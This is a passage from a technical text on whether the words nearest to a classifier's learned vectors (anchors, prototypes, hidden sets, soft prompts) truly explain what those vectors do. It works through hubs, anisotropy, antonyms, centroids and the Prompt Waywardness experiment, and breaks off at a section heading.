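Jiang, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable contrastive word mover's embedding*, learned a separate set of vectors, called an anchor, for each class. A set can represent several themes within a class, whereas a single vector has to represent everything the class's texts have in common. The model resembles RepSet, except that each set belongs to a class and there are no output weights. It assigns a document to the class whose anchor is nearest by the word mover's distance.

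Jiang and colleagues multiplied pre-trained word vectors by a learned matrix, which can stretch and rotate the word space to suit the task. In their version of the distance, a document and an anchor each have a total weight of 1. Each word's share of the document's weight is its frequency, and the anchor's points share its weight equally. Moving weight from a word to a point adds the amount moved times the squared distance between them to the total.

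For each training document, the model compares the anchor of the correct class with the anchor of every other class. One of the two losses that Jiang and colleagues tried, the triplet loss, is the sum over the other classes of

max(distance to the correct anchor − distance to the other anchor + 10, 0)

This loss is zero only when the correct anchor is nearer than every other anchor by at least 10.

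To find the words that characterise a class, Jiang and colleagues did not simply list those nearest to its anchor. They defined the importance of word w for class c as

I(w, c) = Σ D(w, k) − (Y − 1) · D(w, c)

where the sum covers all classes k other than c, Y is the number of classes, and D(w, k) is the distance from the word to the nearest point of class k's anchor. Suppose there are three classes and "match" is at a distance of 1 from all three anchors. Its importance for cricket is 1 + 1 − 2 × 1 = 0. If "wicket" is at a distance of 2 from the cricket anchor, 8 from football and 9 from tennis, its importance is 8 + 9 − 2 × 2 = 13. A nearest-word lookup would put "match" ahead of "wicket" on the cricket list. The importance formula would also filter out a word like "sport" from the RepSet lists if it fits every class equally well.

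The formula still differs from the model's calculation. It matches every word to its nearest anchor point, while the word mover's distance requires the document's weight to be divided equally among all the anchor points. Suppose the vectors have one dimension, class A has anchor points at 0 and 10, and both anchor points of class B are at 5. A word at 0 has a distance of 0 from A and 25 from B, so its importance for A is 25. But if a document consists only of this word, half its weight must go to the point at 10. The document's distance from A is then ½ × 0 + ½ × 100 = 50, and its distance from B is 25. The model therefore assigns the document to B, although its only word is important for A.

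On the BBC sports articles, the model's error was 1.7% with the triplet loss and 2.4% with the other loss. The label-trained word mover's distance, which has no anchors, had a similar error of 2.1%. Jiang and colleagues listed the thirty most important words for each sport. As a check, they counted how often the thirty cricket words occur in the articles and found that 64 of the 66 occurrences were in cricket articles.

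The list is quite specific to cricket, at least in this collection. But its thirty words occur only 66 times in the 737 articles, an average of 2.2 times per word. Words this rare can influence few predictions, and more common cricket words may account for most of them. A rare word can get a high importance simply because its pre-trained vector lies in the right region, even if the word hardly ever appeared in the training data. The count also measures only how words are distributed over the articles, not how removing a word changes the model's prediction.

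The team also applied the method to 146 biology lab reports that human readers had graded for the quality of their scientific reasoning. The important words for the better reports include "relative", "predominantly" and "disproportionately", and those for the weaker ones include "method", "procedure" and "standardize". Jiang and colleagues, who include education researchers, connect the first group with qualified claims and the second with mere descriptions of laboratory work. A list based on word frequencies did not contain comparable words. Their interpretation is plausible and could be useful to a teacher, but the model misclassified 20% of the reports, compared with 16.6% for the version without anchors. It is therefore uncertain how much readers can learn about the human grades from these words, and the words' effect on the model's predictions remains untested.

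### Features that count against a class

In all the designs so far, a text fits a class by being close to something. In 1977 the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed that people instead judge similarity by comparing sets of features. Shared features make two things more similar, and features that only one has make them less similar. Unlike distance, this similarity can depend on the direction of the comparison. For example, people may find Canada more similar to the United States than the United States to Canada.

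Doumbouya, Manning and Jurafsky (2026), in *Tversky Neural Networks*, turned this theory into a layer that a neural network can learn. The network learns a bank of feature vectors and one prototype vector for each class. An input or a prototype has a given feature if its dot product with that feature's vector is positive. If A is the set of features of the input and B that of the prototype, the score of the class is

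θ · f(A ∩ B) − α · f(A − B) − β · f(B − A)

A ∩ B contains the shared features, A − B those that only the input has, and B − A those that only the prototype has. The function f turns a set of features into a number, using the sizes of the dot products. The weights θ, α and β set how much each part counts.

Suppose f counts features, and θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.2. The prototype of the positive class has the features praise, food and friendliness. A review with praise and food shares two of these features and lacks one, so it scores 2 − 0.2 = 1.8. If the review also has the feature complaint, its score falls to 2 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 1.3, because the positive prototype lacks that feature. A word list for the prototype might contain words for praise, food and friendliness, but we would not expect it to contain words for complaints, so it would miss this evidence against the class.

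Reading the prototypes of all the classes together recovers some of this evidence. If complaint belongs to the negative prototype, it raises the negative score and lowers the positive one. If it belongs to neither, it lowers both scores by 0.5 in this simple version, so their difference stays the same. In networks the team trained for a 2025 version of the work, α was larger than β, so features found only in the input counted more than those found only in the prototype. This makes reading the prototype alone especially risky.

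The 2025 version tested image recognition and language modelling, the task of predicting the next word or word piece, but not text classification. The abstract of *Tversky Neural Networks* for the 2026 ICLR conference reports results for the same two tasks. Accuracy on bird photographs was 2.36 percentage points higher than with an ordinary linear layer. In GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the new layers reduced the number of parameters by 34.8% and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 7.8%.

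The conference version adds examples with words, in which Doumbouya and colleagues compare the features of "love" and "like". The words for the features that only "love" has include "adore", "affection" and "romance", but also "hate", "hatred" and "dislike". The words for the features that only "like" has include "akin" and "resembling", along with "unlike". These lists separate the two meanings of "like" well, since words about comparison appear only in the second list. They separate positive from negative sentiment less well, because opposites such as "adore" and "hate" appear in the same list. The list for the features both words share contains "loves" and "adore", but also fragments such as "arrang", "comr" and "neighb", whose connection to either word is hard to see.

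### Sentences and descriptions instead of words

Some methods from 2025 and 2026 also compare texts with learned vectors, or look for the meaning of a class, but they explain the result with whole sentences or short descriptions. *Learning to Explain* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2025) uses sentence prototypes to explain classifications made by large language models. Its system, ProtoSurE, divides a text into sentences, converts each sentence into a vector and measures the vector's cosine similarity to each of 10 to 100 learned prototypes. A linear classifier turns the similarities into class scores. The reader sees each prototype as the training sentence nearest to it.

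In their illustration, the sentence "The room was spotless and the bed was extremely comfortable" has a similarity of 0.92 to a prototype about cleanliness. The prototype's weight for the positive class is 0.95, so the sentence adds 0.87 to the positive score. This explanation includes the output weight, which the published RepSet lists left out. Whole sentences also preserve negation and other context. The reader still has to guess which property of the nearest sentence matters, and that sentence may not be very close to the prototype.

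Like the DISK-CSV student, ProtoSurE is limited because it is a substitute trained to imitate another model. Across four language models and four collections of texts, it gave the same label as the language model 89.58% of the time on average. In the other cases, its explanation supports a different answer. Wei and colleagues also tested whether the sentences that ProtoSurE ranks highest matter to the language models themselves, using six measures such as the effect of removing those sentences. ProtoSurE had the best average rank among five explanation methods on all six. This is more direct evidence about the original model than Babiker and colleagues gave for their student.

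*Label Forensics* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains classifiers that reveal only the label they assign. The method takes words from a dictionary database, asks a language model to write sentences with them, and keeps the sentences to which the classifier assigns the label in question. It then selects representative sentences and generates variations of them. A language model proposes short descriptions of what the selected sentences have in common, and another model checks how many sentences support each description.

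Du and colleagues tested the method on five classifiers. On average, 92.24% of newly generated sentences received the intended label, but the descriptions were less reliable, so sentences that reliably receive a label can still lead to a poor explanation of it. For an emotion classifier, the method described the label "anger" as "anger, hatred", which is clearly right. But it described a spam filter's legitimate messages as "brightness, cleanliness", and for a detector of attempts to bypass a chatbot's safety rules, it described such attempts as "fulfillment, prerequisites". The spam result is probably because a filter with two labels has to put every sentence that doesn't look like spam into the other class. The generated sentences may have little in common except the absence of spam, and a description of their shared subject then misses what defines the class.

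A word list can also be based on what a vector does. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, built language models, called PRISM, that predict the next word or word piece with the help of learned prototypes. At each position, the model computes the cosine similarity between its internal vector and every prototype and keeps only the few highest positive values. Each active prototype p then adds

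a · Wp

to the scores of all the words and word pieces in the vocabulary, where a is the similarity and W is the model's output table. Ranking the vocabulary by Wp shows which words the prototype raises most whenever it is active.

Ley and colleagues had a language model write a short name and description for each prototype, using these rankings and the training passages in which the prototype was most active. They also trained the prototypes to stay close to the internal vectors of real text, so that these passages would be good examples. PRISM predicts the next word rather than a text's class, but its words come from the same calculation as its scores, so there is no need to show separately that words near a prototype reflect its effect on the scores. The ranking covers only part of each prediction, because the model also adds a remainder for whatever the active prototypes fail to capture.

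## Finding the nearest words, and when they describe the vector badly

PRISM ranks words by the same numbers that it adds to its scores. Most word lists come from a separate lookup that researchers run after training. They have to choose how to measure similarity, which words to search and how many to keep, and each choice can change the list. Single words can't describe some learned vectors well, whatever researchers choose.

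### The lookup, step by step

A nearest-word lookup has five steps:

1. Choose the vocabulary to search.
2. If the feature is a set, choose between looking up each of its vectors and looking up only their centroid.
3. Compute the similarity between the learned vector u and the vector v of every word in the vocabulary.
4. Sort the words from the most to the least similar.
5. Keep a fixed number of words, all words above a minimum similarity, or only words that meet both conditions.

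The usual similarity measures are the dot product, cosine similarity and straight-line distance. The distance depends on the dot product and on both lengths:

‖v − u‖² = ‖v‖² + ‖u‖² − 2 v · u

If all word vectors have length 1, the three measures rank the words identically. Otherwise, the dot product favours long word vectors, distance tends to penalise vectors much longer than u, and cosine ignores length.

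The vocabulary can be the words of the training texts or a larger pre-trained collection. The BBC sports articles contain about 13,000 different words. In *Supervised Understanding of Word Embeddings*, Yerebakan, Bhatia and Shinagawa (2020) searched the top 250,000 words of fastText, a public set of word vectors. Adding words can only improve the best match, but many of the added words never occurred in the training texts, and some may never occur in any text the classifier receives.

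### A worked example

Suppose the class feature is the single vector u = (2, 1) and the vocabulary has two words.

| Word | Vector | Cosine with u | Dot product with u | Distance from u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| goal | (1, 0.5) | 1.00 | 2.5 | 1.12 |
| match | (3, 0) | 0.89 | 6 | 1.41 |

Cosine similarity ranks "goal" first because its vector points in exactly the same direction as the feature. But a model that computes ReLU(v · u), as RepSet does, gives "match" a score of 6 and "goal" only 2.5. If an article contains both words and u is the only vector in the hidden set, the model pairs u with "match", and "goal" adds nothing.

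Distance also ranks "goal" first here, but only because of the length of u. If we double u to (4, 2), the cosines stay the same and both dot products double, so neither ranking changes. The distances become 3.35 for "goal" and 2.24 for "match", so distance now ranks "match" first.

Suppose the feature has an output weight of −0.5 for football and 0.2 for cricket. If an article's only word is "goal", the feature subtracts 1.25 from its football score and adds 0.5 to its cricket score. "Goal", the word nearest to the feature, therefore counts against football, although most readers would take it as evidence for football.

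### Cosines that depend on how training scaled the vectors

The arbitrary scaling that Steck and colleagues found in some recommender models can greatly change the cosines between items. If the model has as many dimensions as items, one permissible scaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0. They also trained a model on simulated choices by 20,000 users among 1,000 items from five groups, and three reasonable scalings of that model produced visibly different patterns of similarity between the items.

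A text classifier has this freedom only if training can change both the word vectors and the class features. If the word vectors stay fixed, rescaling the features alone would change the dot products and so the predictions. Cosine can still give the wrong order in that case, as the worked example shows, but the reason is the length of the word vectors.

Steck and colleagues suggest training the model with cosine similarity from the start, or comparing items by the model's predictions rather than by their vectors. In a text classifier, the second suggestion would mean describing each word by the class scores it produces. Bouhsine recommends keeping the vectors at length 1 during training, which a program can do by rescaling them after every training step or by computing the error from rescaled copies. Bouhsine also accepts the dot product as an alternative.

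Bouhsine overlooks an exception in the proof that a fixed length removes the arbitrary scaling. Suppose two words are at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), so both have length 1 and their cosine is 0. Multiplying the first dimension by 1.22 and the second by 0.71 moves them to (0.87, 0.50) and (0.87, −0.50). Both still have length 1, but their cosine is now 0.5, and dividing the same dimensions of the class vectors by the same numbers would preserve every prediction. This works only because the two words have the same squared coordinates. That is very unlikely in a vocabulary of thousands of varied words, so the recommendation is still sound in practice.

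### Word frequency

Cosine similarity ignores a vector's length, but it can still be affected by how often a word occurs. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) studied word vectors that depend on the surrounding sentence. Using 2,710 pairs of uses of a word with the same meaning, they estimated that the cosine between the two vectors falls by about 0.01 each time the word's frequency doubles. If one word is 1,000 times as common as another, the cosine between two of its uses with the same meaning would therefore be about 0.1 lower.

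This difference is large enough to reorder a list of words with similar cosines. Frequency and the other properties analyzed, such as the number of senses, together accounted for only 24% of the variation, so frequency is far from the only cause. The result may also not apply to classifiers like RepSet, which give each word one fixed vector.

Steck and colleagues recommend reducing the influence of frequency before or during training, because normalising the finished vectors can come too late. Their example is word2vec, which trains by contrasting a word's real neighbours with random words, chosen in proportion to their frequency raised to the power 0.75. A word that is 1,000 times as frequent as another is therefore chosen only about 178 times as often. Steck and colleagues credit this method with impressive word similarities, but they did not measure how much of the frequency effect it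 removes.

### Vectors crowded into a narrow cone

A cosine of 0.7 means little unless we know the typical cosine between unrelated words. If all word vectors share a large common part, they point in roughly the same direction, and all their cosines are high. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, although their second components are opposite. Researchers call such a set of vectors anisotropic, meaning that it is spread unevenly over directions.

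In *Representational Capacity*, Guha (2026) computed the cosines between vocabulary vectors within each of dozens of language models. The models fell into two groups. In the first, the average cosine was typically between 0.1 and 0.9. In the second, the cosines were tightly clustered around zero. Nearly all models in the first group use the same table of vectors for reading words and for predicting them, but so do a few in the second.

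One remedy is to measure how many standard deviations each cosine is above the average for its model. In a model whose vectors are crowded together, the cosines might have an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so a cosine of 0.7 is only one standard deviation above average. In a model with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.04, a cosine of 0.4 is ten standard deviations above average and much stronger evidence of a relationship.

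Another remedy is to subtract the average word vector from every word before computing the cosines. In the example this leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1. A ranking by dot product doesn't need this correction. If every word vector is the sum of a common part m and its own part w, then

u · v = u · m + u · w

and u · m is the same for every word, so it cannot change their order.

Penalizing the average cosine between a model's internal vectors during training doesn't necessarily prevent the crowding. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) tested this penalty and found that it moved the mean of the vectors but did not spread them more evenly across directions. The average cosine of a large set of vectors can be near zero even if half of them point one way along a line and half point the other way.

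### Words that are neighbours of almost everything

In a space with many dimensions, a few words, called hubs, can be among the nearest neighbours of a huge number of vectors. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, counted a vocabulary entry as a hub if it was among the ten nearest neighbours of at least 100 others. If neighbours were spread evenly, each entry would be among the ten nearest neighbours of about ten others.

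The usual explanation is that distances become nearly equal as the number of dimensions grows. Nielsen and colleagues measured 10,000 distances between random points in 300 dimensions. None was below 20 and most were around 25. A point at the centre would be only about 17 from a typical point, so it would be the nearest neighbour of almost every other point without being close to any of them. With cosine, the same effect occurs for a word whose direction is close to the average direction.

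Nielsen and colleagues searched for hubs in the output tables of five language models released between 2022 and 2024. An output table contains the vectors a model uses to predict the next word or word piece. The researchers compared the vectors in each table by distance, both before and after rescaling them to length 1. Distance between the rescaled vectors ranks neighbours exactly as cosine does.

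| Model | Hubs by distance | Most lists with the same hub | Hubs by cosine | Most lists with the same hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 219 | 7,010 | 213 | 480 |
| OLMo | 182 | 16,758 | 2 | 153 |
| OPT | 121 | 49,567 | 131 | 17,868 |
| Mistral | 92 | 15,492 | 42 | 5,908 |
| Llama 3 | 154 | 75,630 | 157 | 9,633 |

When neighbours are ranked by distance, OPT's vocabulary of about 50,000 entries contains one "hub" that is a near neighbour of almost all the others. Ranking by cosine makes the largest hub in every model a near neighbour of far fewer entries, but it nearly eliminates hubs only in OLMo. Most of the top hubs are useless as descriptions. They include runs of spaces, a placeholder called "madeupword0000" and word fragments such as "glimp" and "supernat".

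The fragment "neighb" is Pythia's top hub by cosine. It was also one of the puzzling entries in the list of features that "love" and "like" share in the network of Doumbouya and colleagues. That network was based on a different language model, so "neighb" may not be a hub there, but it would be worth checking whether it is before looking for a meaning in it. The same applies to any word that appears in the lists of several features. For instance, "striker" is in three of the five published RepSet lists, which may be because the three hidden sets resemble it or because it is close to many vectors.

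Nearly equal distances don't explain all of these hubs. In OLMo, Mistral and Llama 3, the distances between vocabulary vectors extend down to zero, and Nielsen and colleagues leave open why these models still have hubs. Training evidently plays a part, since Pythia, measured by cosine, had no hubs after 512, 4,000 or 16,000 training steps, eight after 64,000, and 213 at the end of training.

Hubs also appear when a model uses its output table to predict the next word from a context, but these hubs are very frequent words and symbols, such as "the", "and" and the comma, which are often correct. On one set of texts, Pythia was right 39% of the time when it predicted a hub and 28% of the time when it predicted something else. If we rank the vocabulary by such output scores, common words at the top of the list may therefore reflect what the model does. This depends on using a comparison that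 the model was trained to make. When Nielsen and colleagues applied the same softmax calculation to pairs of vocabulary vectors, which no model had been trained to compare this way, most of the hubs were again junk.

Nielsen and colleagues list eleven methods for reducing hubs and recommend using one for such comparisons, but they did not test any of them on these models. Cross-domain similarity local scaling, one of the eleven, replaces the cosine with

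2 cos(v, u) − r(v) − r(u)

where r(v) is the average cosine between the word and the features nearest to it, and r(u) is the average cosine between the feature and the words nearest to it. Suppose a hub has a cosine of 0.50 with a feature and an r of 0.48, while "wicket" has a cosine of 0.45 and an r of 0.20. Leaving out r(u), which is the same for both, the hub scores 0.52 and "wicket" 0.70, so "wicket" moves ahead. The corrected list is better at showing what is special about this feature. It is worse at showing which words activate the feature, because the model doesn't make this correction.

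### Opposites that lie close together

Word vectors reflect the contexts in which words appear, and opposites often appear in the same contexts. *Revisiting Additive Compositionality* (2021) gives the example of "love" and "hate", which both occur in texts about emotion. In *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?*, Freyaldenhoven (2026) modeled every document as a mixture of topics and showed that an ideal embedding gives two words identical vectors if the ratio of their frequencies is the same in every topic. Suppose "good" makes up 0.4% of the words in the food topic and 0.2% in the film topic, while "bad" makes up 0.2% and 0.1%. "Good" is twice as common as "bad" in both topics, so their ideal vectors are identical. Freyaldenhoven also proved that word2vec recovers the arrangement of the ideal vectors with some distortion.

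In real text the proportions are never exactly equal, so the vectors for opposites are distinguishable but close. In the public word2vec vectors, "good" and "bad" have a cosine of about 0.71. If the vectors have length 1 and a class feature equals the vector for "good", then "bad" activates the feature about 71% as strongly as "good" does. A reader who sees "good" at the top of the list would expect the feature to detect praise, but it also responds strongly to criticism.

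A feature that did separate the two words would be harder to recognise. The feature that separates them best points from "bad" towards "good", along the difference between their vectors. Its cosine is only 0.38 with "good" and −0.38 with "bad", so a lookup with a minimum similarity of 0.5 would return neither word. The strength of the match is therefore a poor guide to how useful a feature is for sentiment classification.

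Word vectors encode the difference between opposites, even though a word's nearest neighbours don't show it. *The Expressive Power of Word Embeddings* (2013) reports classifiers that sorted words into positive, negative and neutral far more accurately than the 33% expected by chance. A nonlinear classifier could also distinguish pairs of synonyms from pairs of antonyms and unrelated words. Quigley (2026), in *Exact Semantic Readout from Compressed Vector Representations*, tested many properties of words in word2vec and in GloVe, another public collection. For most properties, a flat boundary could separate the words with the property from those without it. A text classifier can also learn such a boundary, but the words nearest to its features may not reveal it.

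The survey *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) describes some remedies that push opposites apart while learning the word vectors and others that adjust finished vectors. Nguyen, Schulte im Walde and Vu (2016), in *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction*, used the first approach, adding known synonyms and antonyms to the training. Their vectors were better than earlier ones at distinguishing synonyms from antonyms and at predicting how similar people judge words to be. *Intuitive Contrasting Map for Antonym Embeddings* (2020) describes a network that converts existing vectors into new ones in which synonyms are close and antonyms are far apart. Some pairs labelled as antonyms stayed close, including "fore" and "aft", and "cable" and "hawser". The second label seems to be wrong, since a hawser is a thick rope or cable.

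These remedies can improve an explanation only if the classifier uses the corrected vectors. If we correct the word vectors after training, before the lookup, they change but the class features don't, so the list no longer describes the comparison the model makes. The review lists of Sachan and Kumar suggest that learning the word vectors together with the classes also helps.

### Several senses and several spellings

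Each word has a single vector that covers all its senses, roughly in proportion to how often they occur. Suppose the animal sense of "bat" had the vector (1, 0), the sports sense had (0, 1), and the word's vector were their average, weighted by frequency. If both senses were equally common, the word's vector would be (0.5, 0.5), with a cosine of 0.71 to each sense. If 90% of the uses were about animals, the vector would be (0.9, 0.1), and its cosine with the sports sense would fall to 0.11. A lookup for a cricket feature would then be unlikely to return "bat", even if "bat" in a cricket article were good evidence for the class.

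Yerebakan and colleagues separated the senses of a word by training small linear classifiers on a few example words, with random words as negative examples. After training on "bat", "animal" and "fly", the highest-scoring other words included "bird", "mammal" and "insect". After training on "play", "bat" and "run", they included "running" and "game". Many of the high-scoring words were only different forms of the examples, such as "bats", "flies" and "plays". They did not measure how often the method finds the right sense. On the different task of recognising held-out words of a topic, 30 such classifiers had an average F1 score of 0.88.

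Variants of the same word can also fill up a list. Guha found that some vocabulary entries are the nearest neighbour of ten or more others, mostly variants such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats", so a list of ten words may contain only one idea. Zhou and colleagues found that the cosine between two uses of a word with the same meaning was 0.056 higher if the word had the same form in both, a difference as large as the effect of almost six doublings in frequency.

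In models that divide words into pieces, the nearest entry may be only a fragment. Merging variants and removing fragments makes a list easier to read, but it doesn't identify the longer words that a fragment is part of. We could instead search a vocabulary of whole words, using the model to compute a vector for each one. Those vectors would come from a later stage of the model than the entries in its input table, so this is appropriate only if the class feature also belongs to that stage.

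### Features that are far from every word

Even the word nearest to a random vector can look like a reasonable match. In 300 dimensions, the cosines between a random vector and randomly scattered words average 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.06. Among 250,000 such words, the nearest typically has a cosine of about 0.25, more than four standard deviations above average, purely because there are so many words.

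This makes it hard to set a minimum similarity. Guha proposed the mean plus two standard deviations as a rough boundary between accidental and meaningful cosines, but designed it for pairs of words, not for picking the nearest words from a whole vocabulary. If the cosines follow a bell curve, about 2.3% lie above the boundary by chance, or about 5,700 accidental matches in a vocabulary of 250,000 words. A minimum for word lists has to be higher and account for vocabulary size.

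Even when a vector is built from words, the expected word may not be the nearest. Guha took the vector of "king", subtracted "man" and added "woman", which is a standard way to look for "queen". After Guha removed entries containing "king", "woman" or "women", "queen" and "girl" were among the 40 nearest, but "queen" was not the nearest. RepSet's hidden vectors are also sums and differences of word vectors, with many more terms and a random starting vector, so their nearest words may describe them just as indirectly.

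Yerebakan and colleagues met this problem in a network that sorted sentences from medical reports by the patient's smoking status. The words that most strongly activated one learned feature included "whiner", "cranky" and "tummy", and those for another included "help", "trillion" and "Brainstorm". For comparison, they had given other features in the same network a starting point learned from keywords. After training, one of these still responded most to "mother", "father" and "grandmother". Starting from keywords also improved the network's accuracy. However, the readable features made up only part of the network, and they showed only three features of each kind.

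Researchers have also used nearest words to name the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large dictionary of vectors and approximates each internal vector of another model by adding up a few of them. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the method to CLIP, a model that places images and texts in the same space. Their dictionary had 8,192 vectors, and each image or text could use at most 32 of them. They named each vector after the most similar entry in a list of 10,000 words and 5,000 two-word phrases.

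Kaushik and colleagues used these names to explain a linear classifier that detects blonde hair in photographs. They took the dot product of each dictionary vector with the classifier's weights and listed the names of the vectors with the highest values. This ranking accounts for the sign and size of a feature's effect. With a standard dictionary, however, the names included "cactus", "heron" and "polar bear".

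Many vectors in standard dictionaries are active only for images or only for texts. An image-only vector can be far from every text in CLIP's space, and its nearest word may then have little to do with the images that activate it. Kaushik and colleagues therefore trained the dictionary on images paired with their captions and added the penalty

Σ √(zᵢ² + wᵢ²)

where zᵢ and wᵢ are the amounts of dictionary vector i in the image and in its caption. If the image uses one vector and the caption another, each with an amount of 1, the penalty is 2. If both use the same vector, it is only 1.41, so training favours shared vectors. They also hid the same randomly chosen dictionary vectors from both members of a pair during training.

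On one collection of captioned photographs, the number of vectors active only for images fell from 2,118 to 603. The names for the blonde classifier now included "blond girl", "blonde woman" and "young blonde". They also suggest that the classifier had learned to associate blonde hair with women, a known bias in this set of photographs. These names are much more plausible, but they come from a single classifier, and nobody scored them systematically.

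Kaushik and colleagues checked one name more directly in a similar model for music. They strengthened a feature named "violin" in the request "A peaceful song". The retrieved recording changed from one without a violin to one with a violin in the background, and then to one with the violin as the main instrument. The name therefore matched the feature's effect in this case.

### Why a centroid can mislead

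Averaging a set of vectors can produce a direction that none of them has. Suppose a hidden set contains (1, 0), the vector for "coach", and (0, 1), the vector for "penalty". Their centroid is (0.5, 0.5). If "rugby" is at (1, 1), it has a cosine of 1.00 with the centroid but only 0.71 with each vector in the set. The nearest word to the centroid is then "rugby", even though the nearest words to the two vectors are "coach" and "penalty".

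The effect grows with the size of the set. If n vectors have the same length and are at right angles to one another, their centroid has a cosine of 1/√n with each of them. For 20 vectors, the size of the sets behind the published RepSet lists, that cosine is 0.22. A word could match the centroid perfectly and still be no more similar to any vector in the set than the closest of many random words. Real hidden sets are probably less extreme, because training pulls their vectors towards related words.

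Averaging also preserves what the vectors have in common and weakens what distinguishes them, so the word nearest to a centroid is likely to be a general term for the subject, or a hub near the average direction of the vocabulary. In Freyaldenhoven's model, the average of a document's word vectors corresponds to one particular mixture of topics, and so does the centroid of a group of documents. But there may be no single word for a mixture of, say, 60% cricket and 40% injuries.

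Comparing a word with the centroid also differs from what RepSet does. The word's dot product with the centroid is the average of its dot products with all the vectors in the set, whereas RepSet pairs the word with at most one of them. Suppose a word has a dot product of 10 with one vector and −0.5 with each of the other 19. Its dot product with the centroid is only 0.025, but pairing it with the first vector can add 10 to the matching value.

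Kłopotek, Wierzchoń and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Graph Spectral Clustering For Text Embeddings*, developed a better way to explain centroids that are averages of documents. They divided a collection into groups of similar documents and scored each word w in group C by

impact(w, C) × (v · μ)

where v is the vector of the word and μ is the centroid of the group. The impact is the total weight with which the word's vector enters the centroid, so it depends on how often the word occurs in the group's documents. The scores of all words add up exactly to the squared length of the centroid. A word that never occurs in the group has an impact of 0 and cannot appear in the explanation, however close its vector is.

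To find words that distinguish a group from the others, Kłopotek and colleagues replaced μ, the group's centroid, with the difference between μ and the average of all the groups' centroids. Suppose μ is (1, 1) and the average is (1, 0). Under the original formula, the word "sport", at (1, 0) with an impact of 0.3, scores 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, while "wicket", at (0.2, 1) with an impact of 0.1, scores only 0.12. After the replacement, "sport" scores 0 and "wicket" scores 0.1. Kłopotek and colleagues found the explanations appealing in an example, but they were judging only how plausible the explanations seemed. In their experiments with tweets, the GloVe vectors also produced worse groups than plain word counts.

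A similar weighting would suit RepSet. For each hidden vector, we could add up the values of all the pairs a word forms with it across the training articles. In the worked example, "match" adds 6 each time it pairs with u, and "goal" adds 2.5. If "match" forms 3 such pairs and "goal" forms 40, their totals are 18 and 100. "Goal" would then rank first after all, because it pairs with u more often and not because of its cosine.

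## Vectors whose nearest words contradict what they do

A vector can lie very close to a word and still affect a model differently from that word. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) trained vectors that made a language model classify film reviews correctly, even though the words nearest to the vectors formed an instruction for an unrelated task or a piece of computer code. Their experiment tests the third premise, that a feature affects the model as its nearest words would.

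### Learned prompts

One way to make a language model classify a text is to put an instruction before the text, such as "Is this review positive or negative?" The model converts each word or word piece of the instruction into a vector. Prompt tuning skips the words and learns the vectors directly. Training changes only a list of L vectors, which the model processes before those of the text. This list is called a learned prompt, or a soft or continuous prompt.

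Prompt vectors take the place of word vectors. To read them as words, Khashabi and colleagues replaced each one with the vocabulary entry that had the highest dot product with it. The model never makes this comparison when it processes a prompt. The replacement turns a prompt of 14 vectors into a text of 14 entries.

To control what the text would be, they added a term to the training loss:

loss = classification error + γ · (‖p₁ − e₁‖² + … + ‖p_L − e_L‖²) / L

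Here p₁ to p_L are the prompt vectors, e₁ to e_L are the word vectors of a target text, and γ sets how strongly training pulls the prompt towards that text. With γ = 0, this is ordinary prompt tuning. If γ is very large, the prompt becomes almost identical to the target text and classifies poorly. The main experiments used γ = 0.01.

Every prompt, including those trained without the pull for comparison, also started at the vectors of its target text. Training therefore only had to move the vectors far enough to solve the task while keeping their nearest words the same.

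### Accurate prompts with irrelevant words

Khashabi and colleagues used GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, and 62 target texts, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from a large text collection. The table gives averages over all the targets, with three training runs for each. Overlap measures how many words the prompt's nearest words share with the target text, ignoring articles, punctuation and word endings.

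| Collection | Task | Accuracy without the pull (%) | Accuracy with the pull (%) | Overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | film reviews, two classes | 92.4 | 91.9 | 98.1 |
| SST-5 | film reviews, five ratings | 50.3 | 49.3 | 94.2 |
| AG News | news, four topics | 88.1 | 87.3 | 97.4 |
| Subj | subjective or objective sentences | 90.5 | 89.2 | 95.9 |
| TREC | questions, six types of answer | 88.0 | 86.0 | 86.1 |

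On the first four collections, the overlap was at least 94%, which usually means a single wrong word, and the prompts lost no more than 2% of their accuracy. These losses are relative, so a fall from 50% to 49% counts as 2%. TREC had a lower overlap and a loss of 2.3%. Khashabi and colleagues suggest that effective prompts are generally hard to learn for this collection.

One prompt sorted news with 89.2% accuracy, although its nearest words were an instruction to draw a conclusion from two given facts. Another, whose nearest words were a C++ function that keeps a number within limits, rated film reviews about as well as an ordinary prompt.

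In the published examples, the few nearest words that differ from the target text often fit the real task. "Terrible", one of the five ratings in SST-5, replaced or joined words in both the target sentence and the target computer code. "Category" and the footballer's name "Messi" appeared in prompts for sorting news. On SST-5, the prompts containing "terrible" were one to three percentage points more accurate than those that matched their targets perfectly. These are only a few selected examples, but a little information about the task can evidently show up in the nearest words when the pull toward the target text allows it.

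Target texts that described the task correctly worked no better than irrelevant ones. Khashabi and colleagues wrote five correct descriptions for each collection, and the average loss was about 1.5% with either kind of text. If the words nearest to one prompt describe the task correctly and those nearest to another are about combining facts, a reader therefore has no reason to expect the first prompt to work better.

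Very short prompts were harder to make misleading. With only four vectors, the overlap stayed below 60%, but with 14 or more it was nearly perfect, with little loss of accuracy. Larger models lost less accuracy. On SST-2, the loss was 1.2% for the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and 0.2% for the largest (1.5 billion). Today's models are far larger, so size alone is unlikely to protect them, but the experiment covered only one family of models.

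### Why one word covers many vectors

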